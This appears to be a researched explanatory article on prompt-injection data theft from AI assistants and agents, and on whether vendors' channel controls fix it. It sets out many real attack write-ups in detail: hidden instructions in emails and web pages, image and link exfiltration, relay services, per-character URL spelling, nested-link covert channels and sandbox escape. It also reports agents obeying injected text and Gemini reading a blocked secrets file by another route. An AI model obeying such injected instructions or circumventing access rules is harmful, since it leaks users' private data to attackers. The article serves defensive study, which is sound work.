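# Does blocking exfiltration channels fix prompt-injection data theft?

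## How injected text steals data, and four meanings of "fixed"

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker plants instructions in text that the model should only process, such as an email it has been asked to summarize, and the model follows them. The injection is called indirect when it arrives in an email, a web page or a file, rather than being typed into the assistant by the attacker. If the assistant can access private data, the injected text can make it send that data to the attacker. The path the data takes, such as an image request, a link, a file or a network call, is called an exfiltration channel.

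In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) listed 17 AI products in which researchers had found this kind of theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors repaired almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the path the data had taken. This kind of repair is a channel control, a rule in the software around the model that blocks or restricts an exfiltration channel whatever the model outputs. The model is still as likely to obey the next hostile email, so people disagree about whether the same repair fixed the flaw.

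### An attack on an invented assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can search their mailboxes and answer questions in a chat window. The window shows formatted text and images, so when the model's answer contains an image address, the browser fetches the image from that address.

An attacker sends an employee, Ruth, an ordinary-looking email about an invoice. Below the invoice, in white text on a white background, the attacker has written instructions for the assistant. They tell it to find the door code for the company's server room and end its answer with an image whose URL includes that code.

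The next morning Ruth asks for a summary of her unread mail. The software retrieves the messages, including the hostile one, and places them in the model's input with her request. The model follows the attacker's instructions, searches the mailbox, finds the door code and writes a good summary that ends with the address of an image on the attacker's server. The address contains the code. Ruth's browser sends the address to the server to load the image, so the code ends up in the attacker's log. The image can be a single transparent pixel. The attack is called zero-click because the victim only has to use the assistant as usual.

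Willison recorded a similar real case in January 2026. A hostile email led Superhuman AI, an email assistant, to send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker through an image URL.

A defender can try to make the model ignore the hidden sentences in the invoice email and just summarise it, or can stop the browser from contacting the attacker's server even if the model has obeyed them. The second defence is easier to rely on because a rule about addresses always gives the same result for the same address. A model's output varies from run to run, so an email that fails once may succeed the next time.

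### Why the model obeys

An LLM receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The vendor's standing instructions, Ruth's request and the text of every retrieved email all go into that sequence. Developers mark which part came from whom, and they train models to give the vendor's and the user's words priority over anything in a retrieved document. But the marks are part of the input too, and the model has learned to respect them without anything in its design forcing it to. The root cause of prompt injection is that models can't reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the data they should only process.

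Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because he saw the same underlying problem in both. Programs use SQL to give commands to a database. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a surname and get the database to execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. The database determines what the command is without using that text, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

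In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads security staff to expect an equivalent remedy. A database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. Inside an LLM, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting injections, training models to favour instructions over data and highlighting the data for the model all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as programmers can mitigate SQL injection.

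David C instead compares prompt injection to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a high-privilege program that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Ruth's assistant can open her mailbox and the attacker cannot, so the attacker uses the assistant's access. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve.

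In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to discover injections, and one that it invented illustrates the missing boundary. It was a fake search result that included a fictitious policy and was written in the style of the target model's private reasoning. The target treated the passage as its own earlier reasoning and ran a command that sent out simulated user data.

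### What filters and training have achieved

David C argues from how LLMs work, but a sufficiently well-trained model might still learn to respect the boundary in practice. Experiments can test whether any model has done so.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They tested ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules. Earlier evaluations had mostly replayed fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposed hostile texts, scored how the defended model responded, and repeatedly revised the most promising ones. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

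The defences failed against adaptive attacks, whatever their design. Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Of the four filters, which are separate models that screen text for injections, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful injections looked harmless, often presenting the attacker's task as a step the user's task required, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also reject many legitimate emails. MELON, a defence that relies on a check the attacker does not know about,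 failed 76% of the time when the attacker was unaware of the check and 95% when the attacker knew about it.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, for attacks on filters, the filter's confidence score as feedback. Their percentages therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but don't estimate how often real attempts at data theft succeed.

Commercial models did better in a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all the scenarios, kept it out of its final answer, as Ruth's assistant did. Success rates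 ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least some of the time. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the contestants were running out of ideas. Unlike a real attacker, they could read the conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for.

Those models are now old, and developers have since put great effort into training. Wallace and colleagues simultaneously trained an attacking model and a population of defending models against each other, rewarding the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing the user's task. They call this the largest safety training run on record for an LLM. They used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, which they describe as OpenAI's most robust model to that date, but still write that robustness "remains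 far from solved".

Anthropic's figures show both the improvement and its limits. The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that reports the model's safety tests, includes results from two tests. The first is a Gray Swan benchmark that replays 1,804 attacks from such contests. The second uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic ran the Shade test with and without its "probes", which inspect incoming material for injections before the model acts on it.

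| Model (with extended thinking) | Replayed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Shade: scenarios with at least one success, no probes | Shade: the same, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 has by far the best score on replayed attacks, but no advantage over its predecessor against Shade when the probes are off. Training does matter, since the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, also with thinking on, failed in only 7 of the 40 scenarios without probes. Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the target so well or get so many tries. But its own example of an injection is an email sent to a thousand inboxes. Against replayed attacks, Fable 5.1 fails on 0.1% of single attempts. If each inbox were an independent trial at that rate, the chance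 of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Identical emails to identical models are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attack on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of its programming agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Willison reported in August 2026 that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relayed a new attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate at 80%.

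Other 2026 work finds that models follow injected instructions much more often. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, 19.6% of undefended attack runs ended in compromise, averaged over a mixture of older and newer models. The most demanding test of current models is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). It uses 100 scenarios in which the injected text asks for something harmless and irrelevant, such as recording a health reading while the user is booking a tutor. A model that has accepted the attacker's text as an instruction may still refuse to send out a password because it recognises theft. Harmless requests remove that reason to refuse, so the test measures only whether the model follows injected instructions.

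The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and a leaderboard and could query the target up to 320 times per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the test, resisted every attack in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in one each. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and harmless requests are easier to inject than requests to steal data, so Argon's 34 failures don't predict how often data would be stolen. But they show that the root cause is still present in a leading model of late 2026. The attacker's strength also mattered a great deal. Within the first 150 queries, agents running on weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Argon, while agents running on Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios.

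### The lethal trifecta

If models still sometimes obey injected instructions, though less often than before, a designer can look at what else data theft requires. Willison calls the requirements the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An assistant that combines all three can leak data. He argues that removing any one prevents the theft, even if the model obeys the injected instructions.

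The argument is logical and does not depend on success rates. Without mailbox access, Ruth's assistant has no door code to send. If it reads only messages that no outsider can write or influence, the attacker's sentences never reach it. If nothing it produces can cause a request to an outside server, the code stays in the chat window. But each removal has to be complete, and two of them are hard for an email assistant because the inbox is both the private data and the untrusted content. David C relays a partial solution from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant could not then search Ruth's mail while reading a stranger's invoice. Willison thinks external communication is generally the easiest of the three to remove, and most vendors work on that one.

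The trifecta only concerns data theft. Even if every exfiltration channel is blocked, the hostile email could still make the assistant misstate the invoice or, if it is able to, delete messages. On its help page for Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests, OpenAI acknowledges that an injection may still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

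Suppose Ruth's company reports the theft and the vendor announces a fix. The announcement could mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What has to be true | A change that would do it here | What the attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit fix | The reported attack no longer works | The vendor blocks the attacker's server by name | The same email with a new server |
| Channel fix | No variant of the attack can use that channel | The chat window loads no outside images at all | A link that Ruth might click, or a web request by the assistant |
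| Containment | No channel is left through which injected text can send private data out | The vendor closes images, links, web requests and every other exit | False summaries, deleted mail |
| Root-cause fix | The model no longer obeys instructions found in untrusted content | A model that treats the hidden sentences as part of an odd email | Nothing by way of injection |

Each kind of fix also requires different evidence. An engineer can confirm an exploit fix in minutes by sending the email again. A channel fix requires an argument about both a rule and the software that applies it. Containment requires a list of every way data can leave, and that list goes out of date whenever the product gains a feature. A root-cause fix is the hardest to establish, because no number of failed attacks proves it. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at best fail to show that a defence is broken.

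Suppose the vendor switches off outside images, and the engineer who made the change and the researcher who found the attack both examine the result. They agree that the original email no longer works, that no rewording will get data out through an image, and that the model still follows the hidden instructions and writes the door code into a web address. The engineer marks the report as fixed because it described theft through images, which is now impossible. The researcher objects that it described a model taking orders from strangers, which the model still does. Another test would not settle this, since they already agree on what the result would be. They disagree about what the report was about. On the engineer's reading the work is done, while on the researcher's somebody still has to check whether data can get out through links.

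## Controls on what the assistant displays: images, links and previews

The engineer in that example switched off all outside images. Vendors have more often tried to block only the dangerous ones, because a chat window is more useful if it can show charts and photographs. Every way of doing this relies on an assumption about users, web addresses or servers, and researchers have bypassed most of these controls by finding a case where the assumption is false.

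### Asking the user, and checking the address

In July 2023 Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic that hostile text in an uploaded file could make Claude summarise the user's conversation and put the summary in an image address. Anthropic closed the report two weeks later. According to *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, Claude's chat window stopped loading such images automatically and showed a "Show Image" button instead, so data could leave only if the user clicked. This protection relies on the user being able to tell a hostile image from a harmless one, and Ruth would have little reason to suspect a button under a good summary of her mail. Rehberger called the fix imperfect but agreed that it stopped the automatic theft.

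Rehberger had also told OpenAI about the same flaw in ChatGPT in April 2023, and OpenAI added a control that December. Before showing an image, the ChatGPT web page sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which classified it as safe or unsafe. OpenAI did not publish the criteria, so Rehberger tested the check from outside. In his tests, described in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the check refused an address with a person's email address attached. But when he prepared 36 plain image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, the check accepted nine of them. That was enough for ChatGPT to send him the word "hi" by requesting the images for "h" and then "i".

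This attack works because private data does not have to appear in an address. If the attacker and the model share a list of N addresses, the attacker learns log₂ N bits from each request by seeing which address the model chose. A list of 36 gives about 5.2 bits per request and a list of 1,024 gives 10. A six-digit door code contains just under 20 bits, so in principle four requests from the short list would reveal it, or two from the long one. Each address can be harmless when a filter checks it individually. In practice the attack is slower and less reliable, because browsers don't fetch the same image twice and requests can arrive out of order.

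Later researchers found further gaps in what OpenAI's check counted as safe. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* concluded in 2024 that the check in effect tested whether the address already appeared in the conversation. An attacker who can add text to the conversation can put the whole list of addresses there first. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes a simpler method, which relies on the check always accepting addresses belonging to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search results use Bing links that redirect to the listed sites, so an attacker whose site appeared in Bing could reach it through a Bing address. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger reported finding two other accepted domains on which an outsider could read the server's logs. Tenable told OpenAI about the Bing problem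 in December 2024. In November 2025 Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had patched some of Tenable's findings but that other attack methods still worked.

The check also ran only in the web page when OpenAI introduced it, so the iPhone app had no such protection. This was one reason Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the check "half-baked".

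OpenAI has since tightened the rule. In early 2026, Rehberger reviewed the new version in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. ChatGPT now loads an address without further checks if OpenAI's own web crawler has already found it or if the user typed it. An address that the model has just composed, with a door code at the end, fails this test. Rehberger considers this a significant improvement, but points out that anyone with a large enough website already has 36 addresses in the index. He suggests forbidding the assistant to load the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder, but not impossible, to spell out a secret.

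### Lists of permitted domains

A vendor can also have the browser enforce restrictions through a Content Security Policy (CSP), a header sent with a web page that lists the domains the page may load images and other resources from. The browser applies the policy whatever the model writes. Anyone can read the list, so outsiders can audit it, which they could not do with OpenAI's check. Microsoft used a CSP in May 2023 to fix Bing Chat, its chatbot at the time, after Rehberger reported the attack he explains in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*.

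A CSP image rule is an allowlist, meaning the browser can load images only from the domains listed. It protects data only if attackers can't get hold of what the browser sends to those domains. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had an expired domain on its list. Researchers at Noma Security noticed this and called their attack ForcedLeak. The attacker hides instructions in the enquiry form on a company's website. When an employee later asks Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, about the enquiry, the agent collects the email addresses of other potential customers and puts them in an image address. Willison (2025) recounts that the CSP didn't block the image because the researchers had registered the expired domain.

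According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce deployed its main repair on 8 September. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce took back the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to any URL outside a trusted list. Recovering the domain fixed only this exploit. The new rule is broader because it covers links that the agent writes or calls as well as images, but it is another allowlist that somebody has to keep up to date.

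Superhuman, the email assistant in Willison's January 2026 report, had a different problem with its list. The CSP allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and collect answers written into its web address. The injected text made the assistant build an image address that would submit Ruth's mail to the attacker's form. Her browser would have contacted only Google, and the attacker would have read her mail in the form's results.

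A permitted server can also pass the data on. Many large services will fetch a web address that a user gives them, for example to make a thumbnail or translate a page. If such a service is on the list, the attacker can have the browser request an image from it and supply the attacker's own address for the service to fetch. The browser's policy can't block the service's request to the attacker because the browser doesn't make it. Web developers have long known this weakness as server-side request forgery. Attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot have used both Bing and Microsoft Teams as relays.

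### Filtering images or removing them

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has tried both filtering and removal in its programming assistant, Copilot Chat. In 2024, a researcher showed that injected text in a program's code could steal data through images, and GitHub responded by disabling images from untrusted domains (Willison, 2024, *GitHub Copilot Chat*).

GitHub's own website had an unusually strong filter. Its CSP blocked images from domains that GitHub did not own. To display images hosted elsewhere, GitHub used a proxy called Camo, which fetched them for the reader. As SecurityWeek explains, Camo fetched only addresses that carried GitHub's cryptographic signature. A model can't forge that signature, so it couldn't make up an address containing a password and have Camo fetch it.

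Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher got round the signatures. GitHub signs the image addresses in any text that a user submits, so the researcher obtained a valid address in advance for every letter and symbol. The injected text listed these addresses and asked Copilot to play a game in which it spelled out the private text with the images. The order of the image requests then revealed the secret. This worked because the signatures showed that GitHub had approved each address but did not limit what a sequence of them could spell. Rehberger had used the same trick on ChatGPT two years earlier.

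GitHub responded on 14 August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat, according to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*. A filter has to correctly allow or block each image, and the correct decision can depend on who currently owns a domain, what a server does with a request, and which images came before. Turning images off removes the need for these decisions and closes the image channel, as long as images stay off in every version of the product. It also means Copilot Chat can't show a diagram, even when the user wants one.

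Blocking images does not stop data from leaking through links. A link normally sends nothing until someone clicks it, but many workplace chat programs "unfurl" links, which means they automatically fetch the linked page to show its title and a picture. Suppose Ruth's assistant posts its answers in such a program, and the hidden instructions now make it include an ordinary link with the door code in it. Even if Ruth ignores the link, the chat program fetches it and the code ends up in the attacker's log. Turning off unfurling for the assistant's messages makes the theft depend on a click again, provided no other program, such as a security scanner, opens links automatically. It also requires the assistant's developers to think about software that may belong to another company.

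### Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025–2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from GitHub Copilot, answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. By early 2025, Microsoft had given it a classifier that screened incoming text for injections, a filter that removed outside links and images from answers, and a CSP that limited where the browser could load images from. Security researchers have since published three rounds of attacks that got past all of these defences.

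Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found the first, EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how the team got past each defence. The hostile email evaded the classifier because its instructions seemed addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The email repeated them under many headings, such as staff induction and leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it for a wide range of questions.

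The filter on links failed because it recognised only one style of link in Markdown, the plain-text notation in which Copilot writes its answers. It caught links with the address directly after the text, but missed those with a label after the text and the address on a separate line. The software that showed the answer displayed both as links. The same gap existed for images. A filter of this kind works only if it recognises everything that the display software will treat as a link.

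The CSP still stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server. Its list of allowed image sources had 29 entries, several covering every subdomain of a large Microsoft service, and Aim Labs searched them for a service that would relay requests. A SharePoint feature would fetch outside addresses only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service would fetch them unconditionally. The browser therefore requested an image from Teams, which requested it from the attacker's server, using an address that contained whatever Copilot had selected as the most sensitive information in its context.

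Aim Labs had reported the flaw in January 2025. On 11 June, Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Microsoft's fix was in place. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. But the list of permitted domains that Ravia published also included Bing, which was still on the list a year later.

SearchLeak, published in June 2026 by the security company Varonis, used that entry. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot search page for company data. The link contained text in the place of a search query, which Copilot treated as an instruction and carried out. Microsoft had a filter that turned any web code in Copilot's answer into harmless visible text. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that the filter ran only when the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it. The browser therefore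 requested the image as soon as the image code arrived, before the filter removed it. The request went to Bing's search-by-image feature, which fetches a picture from any address to analyse it, and Bing delivered the stolen text to the attacker.

Taler advises vendors to sanitize output when they display it and to treat every allowed domain that fetches URLs for users as a possible exfiltration channel. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers in early June, according to *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

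Less than three months later, the team that had found EchoLeak reported three more attacks to Microsoft, this time zero-click. The team is now called Cato AI Labs, after Cato Networks bought Aim Security. Simonovich (2026) made the attacks public in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026. All three begin with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question, even if the victim never opens it. The classifier again let the email through because the instructions looked like legitimate requests, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*.

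In one attack, Copilot put confidential data in an image address and Bing relayed it. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), compares this channel to SearchLeak's, but notes that SearchLeak had required a click. Microsoft's June patch was therefore an exploit fix rather than a channel fix, because it had stopped one route through Bing but Bing could still serve as a relay.

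Another attack avoided the chat window. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and the injected text made it put a link containing private data into one of them and save it to the company's online storage. Microsoft's servers then followed the link while processing the new file in the background. In the team's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. As with unfurling, a server fetched the link automatically. A CSP on the chat page could not prevent this because no browser loaded the link.

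The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs model-written programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that allows no network traffic in or out, according to Microsoft's documentation. The researchers broke the isolation, and the program sent the data straight to their server. Another team had also broken out of a Copilot sandbox that summer, starting from a malicious document (Lahav, 2026, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*). Custom agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools can also use the code interpreter, but Antipov writes that nobody has confirmed the flaw in them.

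Cato's researchers directed AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts. Aim Labs had described its 2025 search for a relay as tedious, and agents make that kind of work much easier.

The table gives each flaw's severity from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale. The EchoLeak and SearchLeak scores are from The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, which attributes SearchLeak's low score to the click it needed. Microsoft still rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) matches each ReLeak patch to its attack.

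| Attack | How the data left | CVSS score | Reported to Microsoft | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Image, relayed by Teams | 9.3 | January 2025 | By June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Image, relayed by Bing | 6.5 | By early June 2026 | Early June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Image, relayed by Bing | Not yet public | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Link in a generated file, followed by Microsoft's servers | Not yet public | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
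| ReLeak, code | Direct request from the sandbox | 8.6, raised from 7.4 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

Microsoft fixed the Bing relay last of the three ReLeak attacks, and neither Antipov nor Faisal describes what it changed. If Microsoft only blocked the Bing feature that Cato used, another permitted service that fetches addresses would reopen the channel. If Copilot no longer loads any image whose address the model composed, the image channel is closed regardless of what Bing does. Neither change would affect the other two ReLeak attacks, in which Microsoft's own servers and the model's own code made the requests.

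## Controls on what the agent may request: address rules, allowlists and network limits

An agent is an assistant that takes actions as well as writing answers, such as opening web pages, running programs or sending messages. Most of what it does bypasses the chat window, as two of the ReLeak attacks did. The vendor's servers often carry out these actions, and the user may see no sign of them. The vendor therefore needs controls between the model and the network as well as on the display.

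*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack of this kind on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Radware put an email with hidden instructions in a mailbox and asked Deep Research to go through the day's messages. The agent found an employee's name and home address in another email, added them to a web address and opened it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither a browser's CSP nor an employer's network monitoring could intercept it. ChatGPT checks image addresses, but Radware found no similar restriction on the pages the agent could open.

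The agent refused to include personal details in a web address until the email included an instruction to encode them first, supposedly to keep them secure. Radware reports that this version of the email worked every time, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes the same email and gives a success rate of 50%.

### Addresses that the agent did not compose

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, about six weeks after Radware reported it. After the fix, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT could open an address only as it had received it, with nothing added to the end. This rule protects the user's data only if an address written by somebody else can't reveal it.

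Radware got round it with a new malicious email that used Rehberger's 2023 method of spelling out the private text with ready-made addresses. To keep the characters in order, the researchers prepared a separate address for each character in each position, so a 7 in third place had a different address from a 7 in fifth place. Covering 36 characters in ten positions requires 360 addresses. ChatGPT opens each address at most once per ten-character block, so this version would also get round Rehberger's proposal to forbid repeat visits.

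Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. The following month, OpenAI explained that under its current rule, the spelling method works only with addresses already in its crawler's index. If the crawler has not seen an address, ChatGPT either has to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons for not relying only on a list of trusted sites. Many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. By March 2026, the check against the crawler's index also covered searches and page visits in Deep Research.

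Anthropic had introduced a similar rule in September 2025 for web_fetch, the tool that Claude uses to open web pages. Claude could open only addresses that the user had supplied, that a web search had returned, or that appeared in a page it had already fetched, and not ones it had composed itself. Willison pointed out at the time that developers who build products on Claude often paste emails and documents into the part of the input reserved for the user's message, so the tool would accept an attacker's address in them as the user's.

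Claude's chat product could leak data because it was allowed to follow links in fetched pages. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) first asked Claude to open an address on his server with his name at the end, and the tool refused. He then built a site whose home page linked to one page for each letter of the alphabet. The page for "a" linked to pages for "aa", "ab", "ac" and so on. When he asked Claude to spell his name by following the links, each request in his server's log added one letter of the name.

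If all 26 links are equally likely, choosing one conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Each request reveals one letter, so a ten-letter name takes ten requests after the home page and carries at most about 47 bits. Paul's server created each page only when Claude requested it, so he did not have to prepare pages in advance for all of the roughly 141 trillion ten-letter strings. With one link for each pair of letters, or 676 per page, the same name would take five requests. Limiting the number of requests would make long documents hard to steal this way but would do little to protect a short password.

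Paul still had to make Claude spell out the name without the user asking. He disguised the site as a coffee shop behind a security check from Cloudflare, which protects websites from automated visitors. He added a notice that AI assistants had to identify their users by finding them in an alphabetical directory, one letter at a time. His server showed this notice only to Claude, so a person checking the site would not have seen it. Claude, which has access to a summary of the user's past conversations, gave away the user's name, employer and home city.

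In July 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic had closed the hole by no longer letting web_fetch open links from pages it has fetched. The fix stops every version of the nested-link attack, but it also stops Claude from following links through an online manual. Claude can still choose which search results to open, so an attacker who got 26 suitable pages into the results could, in principle, learn 4.7 bits from that choice.

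Any fixed set of addresses can leak data if the secret determines which of them the agent opens, as with ChatGPT's images, no matter who wrote the addresses. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb calls this a covert channel, a term from a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson for a path that nobody designed to carry information. The timing and order of requests can also leak data. dyb suggests letting Claude follow links only on domains that the user has named in the conversation. This would preserve some browsing but would not protect a user who asks Claude to visit the hostile site. A designer can close the channel completely only by making the agent's choices independent of private data or by preventing the attacker from observing them.

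### Permitted destinations

An allowlist lets the agent contact only approved domains, which is meant to prevent the attacker from observing anything. Like the lists of image sources, it fails if an outsider can receive data through one of those domains.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with a user's files, could by default contact only a short list of domains. The list included the domain of Anthropic's API, which can store files. In January 2026, Willison described how the security company PromptArmor exploited this. The injected text contained an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent used the key to upload the victim's files to that account, where the attacker could download them. Checking only the domain can't prevent this, because the user's account and the attacker's are on the same domain. The software would also have to check which account each request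 uses.

Anthropic had reason to expect the attack, because Rehberger had published the same route in October 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, using the code interpreter in ordinary Claude. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reported that Anthropic responded by accepting such flaws as reportable and urging users to monitor Claude's access or turn it off. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes another attack through the file service, on a Claude chat with no added tools or connected accounts.

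In November 2025 PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A web page posing as a technical guide contained instructions in one-pixel type that made Google's Gemini model collect passwords and pieces of code and open a web address containing them. Antigravity's browser tool had an allowlist, but Willison noted that Google's default list included a public request-logging service. Anyone can create an address there and read every request sent to it, so the attacker did not need their own server.

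By default, Antigravity also refused to open files that the programmer had excluded from the project's shared code. This should have protected the passwords, because programmers usually keep them in such files. The rule blocked Gemini twice, but Gemini then read the file with a command-line program, which the rule did not cover.

A permitted site can leak data even if it never shows the attacker a request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could open any page on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models, without asking the user. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that Hugging Face counts the downloads of each file. Injected text could therefore have Claude Code fetch particular files that the attacker had published, and the attacker could recover the data from the counts. Twenty files would be enough for Ruth's door code. The agent would write the code as a 20-digit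 binary number, with one file for each digit, and fetch each file whose digit is 1. An allowlist that approves whole domains prevents neither the use of a permitted site nor the choice among its fixed addresses. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026).

### Controls that cover only part of the product

Some attacks succeeded because the vendor's software did not apply a suitable rule everywhere. Microsoft's Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot, removed sensitive data from an address before opening it. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a test in which Copilot tried to send out a secret phrase. The safeguard deleted the phrase from the first request but did not check the second, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. They suspected that Microsoft had limited the check to save time. The attack started when the victim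 clicked a link that led to Copilot's real website and contained the attacker's prompt. After that, the attacker's server could respond to each stolen item with a request for another, even if the victim had closed the chat.

Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, about five months after Varonis reported it, according to The Next Web. By then Varonis had reported another attack on Copilot Personal, CoSnitch, in which Copilot searched the victim's connected Gmail account, encoded what it found in a web address and opened the address as if to summarise the page. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) dates Microsoft's patches for this attack to 18 August 2026. The January patch therefore seems to have left Copilot able to open addresses it had composed from private data, a behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic had restricted in 2025.

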